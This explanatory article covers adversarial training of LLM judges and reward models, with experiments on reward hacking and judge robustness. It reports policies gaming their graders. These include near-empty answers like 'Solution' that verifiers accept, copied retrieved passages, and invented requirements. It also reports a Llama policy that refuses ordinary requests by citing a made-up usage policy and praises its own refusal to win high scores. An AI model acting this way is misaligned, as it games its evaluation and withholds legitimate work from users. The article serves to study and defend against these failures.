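# Adversarial training of LLM judges

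## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean to train one adversarially?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares another model's outputs. Judges replace human readers, who are slow and expensive, in evaluation and reinforcement learning. In evaluation, a judge's scores rank finished models. Reinforcement learning makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely, so when the judge's score is the reward, the model in training (the policy) shifts towards whatever scores well. If the judge gives high scores to some kind of bad answer, training makes that kind of answer more common. This can happen even with a strong judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a policy with 8 billion parameters can learn to produce patterns that fool GPT-4.1.

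Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen because they make it fail. For an LLM judge, those inputs are bad answers that it scores as good. Developers write them by rule, search for them, or train a second model, called the attacker, to produce them. They then label these answers as bad, add them to the judge's training data, and train the judge again. Most of the difficulty is in the labeling, because someone has to establish that an answer is bad when the judge has scored it as good.

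### Three kinds of judge

For example, a model might be asked how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. The model answers that there are 20 minutes until 10:00 and another 75 after that, so the journey takes 95 minutes.

A reward model reads the question and the answer together and outputs a single number. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe the usual design: a pretrained language model whose final layer feeds a linear projection that outputs one score, instead of predicting the next word as a chatbot does. The train answer might score 2. That 2 means nothing by itself, because adding ten to every score would not change any ranking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero before they compared the models.

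A prompted judge is a general language model with instructions. One prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tells the model to act as an impartial judge, explain its assessment, and finish with a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed, machine-readable format. The train answer might get a 9. The pairwise template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead shows two answers and asks which is better. If the other answer were "about two hours", the judge should pick the 95 minutes. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) puts these formats under one definition, in which one sample gets a score, two get a comparison, and more than two get a ranking.

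A judge's scores can contradict its pairwise preferences. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet prefer the second when it sees them side by side. Its pairwise preferences can also be circular, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Reinforcement learning requires a number for each answer, so developers convert comparisons into scores. They often pair the policy's answer with a reference answer and use the probability that the judge picks the policy's answer as the score. Wang and colleagues count wins instead. If the policy samples four answers to the train question and the 95-minute answer beats the other three, its reward is three times a scaling constant. Researchers often fine-tune judges that write out their verdicts, and call the fine-tuned judges generative reward models.

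A verifier decides only whether an answer is correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a question, a reference answer and a response and returns YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. If the reference is "95 minutes", the train answer gets 1 and "about two hours" gets 0. Some verifiers must judge correctness without a reference answer.

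Another answer is wrong because it treats the times as decimals. It subtracts 9.40 from 11.15 to get 1.75, converts 1.75 hours into 105 minutes, lays this out in numbered steps and ends with a claim that the result checks out. A reward model that has learned to associate numbered steps with quality might score it 3, above the correct answer. A prompted judge might rate it 9. A verifier with the reference answer should reject it, but verifiers make cruder mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that some strong models often accept a response containing only the word "Solution".

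### What a deceptive answer costs a reward model

Reward models usually learn from pairs, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first answer is the preferred one. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

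$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the correct train answer 2 and "about two hours" 1. The gap is 1, so the probability $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the rejected answer is instead the decimal one, which scores 3, the gap becomes −1. The probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to about 1.31.

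Training updates the model's weights using the slope of the loss, which has size $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$ with respect to the gap. The size is 0.27 for the ordinary pair and 0.73 for the deceptive one. It is only 0.018 for a pair that the model already separates by 4 points, so one deceptive pair affects the scores about as much as forty easy ones. A few deceptive answers can therefore change a judge that has already seen many ordinary comparisons.

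Zhao and colleagues similarly train a verifier to maximise the probability of the correct verdict. If the verifier puts 90% on YES for an answer labelled NO, its loss is about 2.3, compared with 0.11 if it had put 90% on NO.

### The policy's objective and reward hacking

Once the judge is ready, the policy trains against it. The standard objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give it, is the judge's score minus a charge for drifting from the starting model:

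$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started as, and $\beta$ controls how strongly drift from that model is penalized. The second term is the KL penalty. The divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

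Suppose the starting model gives the decimal answer once in a hundred attempts and the correct one once in five. A policy that always gives the decimal answer has a divergence of $\ln 100$, about 4.6, and one that always gives the correct answer has a divergence of about 1.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the totals are 2.54 for the wrong answer and 1.84 for the right one, so the policy scores higher by giving the wrong answer. The right answer scores higher only when $\beta$ exceeds about 0.33. The penalty depends only on how rare an answer is, so an excellent answer gets the same penalty as an equally rare deceptive one.

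In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the policy's real quality was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured quality with a gold evaluator, a trusted standard that the policy never trains on. This evaluator was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, standing in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which were used to train weaker reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When policies were optimised against the weaker models, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the paper fits the gold score with the curve $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root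 of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the weaker reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and further optimisation past that point lowers the gold score.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy's score from the judge rises while its gold score stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimisation slightly more narrowly, as the regime in which a higher judge score strictly lowers the true reward. This excludes cases where the gold score only stalls.

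Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value but receives reward only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. They prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant. Taken literally, this means that no useful but imperfect judge is safe under every kind of optimisation. They acknowledge that the definition is demanding, since it counts any such pair of policies, even if training would never reach them. Adversarial training aims more modestly to remove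 the mistakes that a policy is likely to find.

A policy finds a judge's errors because its answers change during training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward model learns from a finite set of answers and has to extrapolate as training carries the policy further from that set. Adding more ordinary comparisons helps, but slowly. In Aouad and colleagues' analysis, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence. When data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain means raising $M$ to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. But their proof assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which pairs of answers to compare. Adversarial training chooses pairs because the current judge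 gets them wrong, so the limit does not straightforwardly apply to it.

### The loop: attack, label, retrain

Adversarial training came to judges from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

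The inner part is the attack: it looks for the small change $\delta$ to image $x$, within an allowed set $S$, that makes the classifier's loss $L$ as large as possible. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that worst case as mild as it can. For a reward model, the corresponding problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{y\in B(x)} -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

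where $B(x)$ is the set of answers to $x$ that really are worse than $y^+$. In practice developers approximate it with a loop:

1. Hold the judge fixed and look for answers that it scores too highly.
2. Establish which of those answers are bad, and discard the others.
3. Add the bad ones to the training data as rejected answers, and retrain the judge.
4. Attack the new judge, which may have new mistakes, and repeat.

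In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch each round. They stopped after two rounds because their attacks no longer succeeded, though another attacker might still have found a weakness.

The image version gives a stronger guarantee. If the loss is small for every change in $S$, no permitted attack can work, and Mądry and colleagues give evidence that gradient methods come close to finding the worst change. Even so, under the strongest attacks, their best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. With text, the search isn't limited to a small neighbourhood like $S$, because the set $B(x)$ contains bad answers of every length and style, and an attacker samples only a tiny part of it.

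A more important difference is that when an attacker writes a whole new answer, that answer has no existing label. An attacked image keeps its original label because a picture of a cat with an imperceptible change is still a picture of a cat.

### The labelling problem

The idea of applying this method to the reward itself goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei and colleagues proposed "adversarial reward functions". A reward agent would search for situations that the learning system rated as high in reward but that a human would label as low. They did not implement the proposal, but they compared it to generative adversarial networks. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two differ.

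*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator estimates whether each sample came from real data or from the generator. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Nobody has to label the samples, because each sample's origin is its label. The paper proves that, with enough capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. This counts as success because the goal is a good generator.

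Adversarial training of a judge aims to produce a good judge, and an answer's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. An attacker rewarded only for high scores could simply give the correct answer, "95 minutes", which deserves its high score and is not an attack. If developers labelled that answer as bad because the attacker wrote it, they would teach the judge to reject correct answers. The effect would be strong because the loss pushes scores down most for rejected answers that score highly, whether those answers are deceptive or mislabelled.

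Bukharin and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a successful attack, in which the judge must rank answer $y_1$ above $y_2$ and the gold evaluator must rank $y_1$ below $y_2$. Running the judge is enough to check the first condition. Checking the second is the labelling problem, which researchers handle in four ways.

Some researchers deliberately create bad answers. Zhao and colleagues had a model answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each response, and labeled each one NO. For example, if a question asks for the intersection of sets A and B, a first sentence saying that we must first find the two sets doesn't answer it. Such labels are easy to produce and rarely wrong, but they cover only the kinds of bad answers that someone thought of in advance.

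Others rely on disagreement between judges. Bukharin and colleagues look for answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low, and they take the gap as a sign of poor quality. Their own check supports this only for extreme cases. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among answers from their attacker, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. The method also misses any answer that fools both reward models.

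When a task has a known correct answer, the label comes from an answer key, so 105 minutes is wrong even if a judge approves of the working. These labels are the most reliable kind, but they cover the fewest tasks. Bukharin and colleagues describe a 2024 effort by Kirchner and colleagues to train a verifier adversarially as limited to tasks with rule-based checks, such as school arithmetic. Faulty reasoning can also pass if it happens to end on the right number. Wang and colleagues identify this problem in their survey as common to all rewards of this type.

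The remaining approach uses signals from inside the judge. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines the reward model's internal representations, the numbers it computes before giving a score, for signs that a policy is exploiting it. This evidence comes from the same model that produced the wrong score, so its usefulness depends on how closely those internal patterns track a gold evaluator's judgments.

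## Why is a more accurate judge not enough?

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers it has never seen, but a better result on that set does not necessarily mean less reward hacking. A larger judge, or one trained on more ordinary data, may therefore not be enough, even though developers might prefer these options because deceptive answers are hard to label.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, tests whether a more accurate judge is enough. They trained judges of several sizes and kinds, measured each on the same fixed set, and then trained policies against them.

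### Test-set agreement did not predict hacking

The gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. It gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, as judges on about 164,000 of these scored examples.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges were first distilled from gpt-oss-120b, meaning they learned to imitate its written reasoning and scores. They were then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(\hat{s}-s)^2/81$, where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ is the gold score. A judge that missed by three points received 0.89. This second stage mostly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

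Liu and colleagues then measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 other answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Finally, they trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps and used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts during training.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
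| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled from medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with low effort, but below the high-effort level on average |
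| 8B, reasoning, distilled from low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium effort |

The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the 4B reasoning judge did. But policies trained with the 14B judge hacked it, while policies trained with the 4B judge kept improving their scores from the gold evaluator. Three of the judges scored within 0.1 points of 86, yet training with them led to three different outcomes.

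Among policies trained against non-reasoning judges, those with larger judges reached a higher peak and began hacking later, but all were hacking severely by the end. By then, most were getting the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained against.

The rubrics in the table are lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt. They raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, and the trained one's from 87.8 to 89.7, but didn't prevent hacking. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with the 14B non-reasoning judge, and the policy hacked the judge at all four penalty weights, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.1.

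### How a judge can be 95% accurate and always wrong

A test set samples typical answers, so it measures how often the judge is wrong about them. Reinforcement learning searches for the answers that score highest, which include those the judge overrates most. How rare a mistake is at the start of training therefore matters much less than whether the policy can find and repeat it.

Suppose a verifier gives the right verdict on 9,500 of 10,000 answers from the starting policy, so it is 95% accurate. Of its 500 errors, 490 have nothing in common. The other ten are wrong answers that end by claiming that someone has checked the result, and the verifier accepts any such answer, whatever the question. Fixing this flaw would raise the verifier's accuracy only from 95% to 95.1%. A test set of 738 answers, the size Liu and colleagues used, has about a 48% chance ($0.999^{738}$) of containing no examples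 of it.

The policy is much more likely to come across one. If it answers 1,000 questions eight times each, about eight of its 8,000 answers will be of this kind. Liu and colleagues trained their policies with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which also samples eight answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation:

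$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the question is too hard for the policy, and the verifier rejects seven of the answers and accepts only the one with the false claim. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The deceptive answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. Training then makes the deceptive answer more likely, so the next batch contains more answers like it, and the process repeats.

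If the policy can honestly solve 60% of the questions, and the verifier's other errors are equally common on right and wrong answers, the policy gets an average reward of about 0.59 per question by answering honestly ($0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05$). It gets a reward of 1 every time it adds the false claim to a wrong answer. If it learns to do this on every question, the verifier will misjudge everything the policy writes while remaining 95% accurate on the original test set.

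The same arithmetic may explain why larger judges only delayed hacking. If this kind of answer were ten times rarer, a batch of 8,000 would still contain about one, and the policy would usually find one within a few batches. A KL penalty strong enough to stop the policy from adopting such answers would also hold back equally rare good ones, as in the train example.

Real judges' errors have patterns. For example, the nearly empty answers that Zhao and colleagues found fool verifiers on many different questions. A verifier that made its mistakes at random would be much safer. If it reversed 5% of its verdicts by chance, a correct answer would earn 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.05, whatever its style, so the policy would still do best by being right. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) includes a control that trains policies against a random grader with the same error rates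 as its Qwen judge.

Held-out accuracy can also fail to predict whether a policy learns anything. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, used four classifiers as rewards for a medical question-answering model. Each classifier checked whether the retrieved evidence supported a claim. Whether training worked depended on the spread of the classifier's outputs during training, not on its accuracy on held-out data. The GRPO formula gives one reason to expect this, because if a classifier gives all eight answers to a question the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from.

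### Reasoning judges and the fooled gold evaluator

The distilled reasoning judges at first looked like a solution. Policies trained with them improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored them highly. The gold score was rising along with the training judge's score, so this was not reward hacking by the usual definition.

However, when Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, they found that it was refusing users' requests. It cited a made-up usage policy that forbade the request, then marked its answer as finished and added an assessment praising the refusal. They found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected.

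In one case, the user wanted an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The model refused, citing an invented rule against writing essays. gpt-oss-120b accepted the rule, found nothing adversarial in the answer, and gave it a 9, although its instructions were to check for answers crafted to get a high score and treat them as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote those instructions several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

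Distillation may explain why the reasoning judges led to this outcome. A judge that learns only gpt-oss-120b's scores can match them on ordinary answers and still differ on strange ones. A policy then learns to exploit mistakes that gpt-oss-120b doesn't share, and the gold score falls. A judge that has also learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b is more likely to make the same mistakes, so an answer that one overrates is more likely to be overrated by the other. The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone fit this explanation. They reasoned too, but they had not seen gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and their policies raised the judges' scores without a matching rise in the gold score. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to that reasoning was essential to the high gold scores, though they did not test directly whether the judges had inherited particular mistakes.

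The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4.1 chose the winner. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower than the Llama policy, so the result depended partly on the starting model.

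Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges that compare two answers. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters picked the same winner as gpt-oss-120b 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a non-reasoning one. The policy trained against the non-reasoning judge hacked it severely. The policy trained against the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts (99.2% and 97.2% before the benchmark's adjustment for style), again by deception. It invented requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

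gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models, so these results don't establish that the same answers would fool judges from other developers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a more demanding standard, a panel of three frontier judges from different model families. When they trained policies against weak verifiers that checked answers against a rubric, the gains did not carry over to the panel. Even strong verifiers could favour answers that were worse overall, because a policy can satisfy every item on a rubric and still fail at something the rubric leaves out.

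A gold evaluator that is itself a model can therefore reveal a problem but can't rule one out. If its score falls while the judge's score rises, something has gone wrong. If both scores rise, the answers may be better, or both models may be overrating them. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes a similar point about leaderboards, that a judge's scores are valid only for the kinds of system verified to be independent of it. Some experiments avoid the problem by using a standard that isn't a language model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), for instance, measures hacking with a deterministic program that checks the reasoning process exactly.

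### Copied text in retrieval systems

Comparing a model-based judge with an answer key also shows how much the judge can miss. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) studied models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Developers often evaluate these models with a judge that has no reference answer and checks only whether the retrieved text supports the response. A response copied word for word from a retrieved document passes this check easily, even if it doesn't answer the question.

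Nagori trained models on easily computed measures of word overlap that stand in for the criteria LLM judges use, and the models learned to copy passages. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers, their accuracy fell from 0.51 before training to an average of 0.21 after. A judge without references would have rated the copied text as highly faithful. PubMedQA's answers are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score about 0.33. The trained models could score lower because they often copied passages instead of answering, and Nagori counted only answers that a model stated itself.

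Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). Some of the gaming was less harmful. When a model stated its answer before the copied text, the copying cluttered the output but didn't affect the answer. Repeating the question inside tags didn't reduce accuracy either.

The copying also distorted the averages developers would look at. RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic measure of whether the documents support an answer, returned no score for 28–41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% for the original models. An average over the scored answers therefore leaves out many of the answers that most need checking.

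*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) finds a similar weakness in models that train on their own judgments. When such a model judges an answer without a reference answer, its verdict is not a reliable sign of whether the answer is correct.

Penalising the unwanted behaviour can make things worse. Nagori tested a common remedy, a capped penalty for bad formatting. Models trained with the penalty had a copying rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for models trained with only a cleaning step. One possible reason is that GRPO compares answers within a group, so once every answer has reached the maximum penalty, the penalty cancels out and no longer discourages anything.

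*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) tried penalties on copying and a KL penalty, but both only moved its policies to other shortcuts. Its own method changes the reward to give credit only for supported sentences that the model writes itself. With this change, models wrote 46% more such sentences at the median.

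## Can a judge be hardened with deceptive answers made by rule?

When developers make bad answers by a simple rule, such as keeping only the first sentence of a solution, they get the labels automatically and don't have to train an attacker. But the judge may learn to reject only the kinds of answers the rules produce.

### Near-empty answers and Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues found their rule after a training run went wrong. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy against a 72-billion-parameter verifier, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, when the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its KL divergence rose sharply. When they gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only the words "Thought Process:". The verifier marked about 90% of the policy's responses as correct, even though the verifier's prompt included the reference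 answers.

They next tested a range of judges with ten near-empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks, two stock opening phrases, and the word "Solution" in four languages. They submitted each one as the complete answer to every question in five benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. None of the ten contains an answer, so a judge is wrong whenever it accepts one.

| Verifier | Average false acceptance | Highest for any one phrase and benchmark |
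| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on ordinary answers) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (the same, plus truncated answers) | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The paper gives the rate as up to 80%, which is about the average for Llama 3 70B. Some individual results were higher. For example, that model accepted a blank space on 95.1% of the questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

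A reference answer should prevent this mistake, since the verifier only has to compare the response with it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models often skip this comparison and instead solve the problem themselves, then check the reference answer against their own solution, so the response hardly matters. That would explain why the Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more near-empty answers than those with 7 and 14 billion. This is still a hypothesis, although the researchers sometimes saw Claude 4 do this.

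To fix this, they added the 20,000 first sentences labelled NO to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the mixture, calling the results Master-RM. They kept the ten test phrases out of the new examples, so Master-RM had to generalise from sentences such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets" to a bare colon.

It did, but most of the drop came before anyone added the deceptive, truncated answers. Another team had already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the 160,000 ordinary answers alone. The resulting verifier, listed in the table as Multi-sub RM, averaged 1.1%, against 12.6% for the original model. Some of that drop may be due to the prompt rather than the training, because the fine-tuned verifiers used a different prompt from the general-purpose models.

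The comparison between Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B is better controlled, because the two share a starting model, a prompt and 160,000 training examples. Adding the truncated answers cut the average rate from 1.1% to 0.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from one benchmark, NaturalReasoning, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four, Multi-sub RM was already at 0.1% or less.

Ordinary data helped a surprising amount, given that its labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, one of the worst judges in the table. Presumably few of the ordinary answers were near-empty, so the smaller model could learn from the larger model's verdicts on real attempts without also learning its mistakes on near-empty ones.

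Truncation covers only the start of an answer. Zhao and colleagues note that a policy might also exploit phrases that come late in a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, but they leave those to future work. They did find more openings by searching a text collection for phrases similar to their own. They tried six on GPT-4o, which accepted them between 5% and 26% of the time on average, depending on the benchmark. The most successful was accepted on half the questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The paper reports these results only for GPT-4o, so they don't show whether Master-RM would reject the new phrases too.

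### New phrases from the models' own predictions

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested Master-RM on four benchmarks with phrases generated by language models instead of chosen by hand. They drew sequences of up to seven tokens from the predictions of six general-purpose models, reasoning that a policy could easily write text to which a language model already assigns high probability.

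The general-purpose models did badly. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, at least one new phrase fooled the judge on 99.9% of questions, averaged over the six models. The ten phrases from Zhao and colleagues managed 71.9% by the same measure. The new phrases also transferred to verifiers that had played no part in producing them:

| Verifier | Fooled by at least one of the ten original phrases | Fooled by at least one new phrase |
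| --- | --- | --- |
| Master-RM | 0–0.02% | 2.3–9.6% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0–0.6% | 2.3–10.8% |
| General-Verifier | 0–0.02% | 0–3.8% |
| Omni-Judge | 0–0.3% | 49.5–99.8% |

Each range covers the four benchmarks. The top two rows are the most informative. Multi-sub RM never trained on truncated answers, yet it did almost as well on the new phrases as Master-RM, with a false acceptance rate on MATH of 10.8% against Master-RM's 9.6%. Training on 20,000 truncated answers nearly eliminated false acceptance of the phrases Zhao and colleagues targeted, but made very little difference to the rest.

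These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because Li and colleagues count a judge as fooled on a question if any of the hundreds of phrases in their set works. If each of 800 phrases worked on a different random 0.01% of questions, the judge would count as fooled on about 8% of questions. No phrase would be useful to a policy, though, because reward hacking requires one that works on many questions. When the researchers attached the phrases to a plausible wrong answer instead of submitting them alone, neither Master-RM nor Multi-sub RM accepted any of 200 wrong answers. Omni-Judge still accepted 58% in a larger test.

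The two papers also report different results for Omni-Judge on the original phrases. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted them 14.3% of the time on average, while Li and colleagues found almost no acceptances. The teams may have set up their prompts differently. Both found that Master-RM almost always rejected the phrases.

### Retraining on the new phrases

The natural response is to add the new phrases to the training data. Li and colleagues first did this with Omni-Judge. They trained it on correct answers labelled correct and on wrong answers that had a phrase attached and were labelled wrong. On the mathematics benchmarks, the share of questions on which at least one phrase fooled the judge fell from 96–99% to 2–6%. However, the test phrases came from the same collection as the training phrases, so the result showed only that the judge could learn a list of phrases.

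A later revision of the paper includes a harder test that uses phrases the researchers kept out of training. They also repeated the search on two of the six general-purpose models, using MATH questions and a different random seed, and found 3,954 phrases that the first search had missed.

| Verifier | Held-out phrases, before retraining | Held-out phrases, after retraining | Phrases from the repeated search, after retraining |
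| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 10.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.5% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| Omni-Judge, phrases as found | 30.4% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge, types of phrase balanced | 30.4% | 10.0% | 12.3% |

Retraining reduced the share of questions on which Qwen3-30B accepted a wrong answer from nearly all to about one in 240. The repeated search brought the rate back up to 10%, still far below where it started. Part of that rise may reflect the larger size of the new set, since each extra phrase is another chance to fool the judge on a given question.

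Omni-Judge did not improve when it was trained on the phrases as the search had found them. One type dominated the collection, and the judge apparently learned to reject that type. Giving each type equal weight brought the rate down to 10%. Training on more distinct phrases made Omni-Judge worse. Its rate on held-out phrases was 1.3% with five phrases, 12.5% with twenty and 99.9% with fifty. The researchers attribute this to the mix of phrases, and the same experiment on Multi-sub RM never produced a rate above 1%. Still, a developer who had tested Omni-Judge with only five phrases could not have foreseen the result with fifty.

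All the retrained judges still accepted correct answers. But in the first version's training data, the phrases appeared only in wrong answers, so a judge could do well by learning to reject any answer containing one of them, without becoming any better at checking answers. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving the retrained Omni-Judge wrong answers without the phrases, and it accepted fewer than 0.1% of them. But the original judge also rejected nearly all such answers, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Attaching the phrases to correct answers would have been a better test, since a judge relying on the shortcut would reject them.

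### Edits that should never raise a score

The training data described so far consists of answers that a verifier should reject. A reward model gives a score instead of a verdict, which allows a more flexible kind of rule. The developer only needs to know that a particular change doesn't improve an answer, not how good the answer is.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) built five training methods on this idea in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They applied the methods to a 3-billion-parameter reward model and to two kinds of model that rank search results.

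The crudest method inserts, deletes or swaps characters, and duplicates, deletes or swaps words. Gradient-guided token swaps are more precise because they use the reward model's own weights to find a damaging replacement. Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding. Replacing a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$ changes the score $r$ by roughly $(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e r$, so computing the gradient $\nabla_e r$ once gives an estimate for every possible replacement.

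Embedding perturbation changes the vectors that represent the text while leaving the text itself unchanged. Training adds a small random vector to the embeddings, takes one gradient step in the direction that most increases the loss, and keeps the total change within a radius $\varepsilon$. It then minimises the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss under this change. Of the five methods, this is the closest to the original one for images because the changes are small and continuous. However, the altered vectors no longer correspond to any words.

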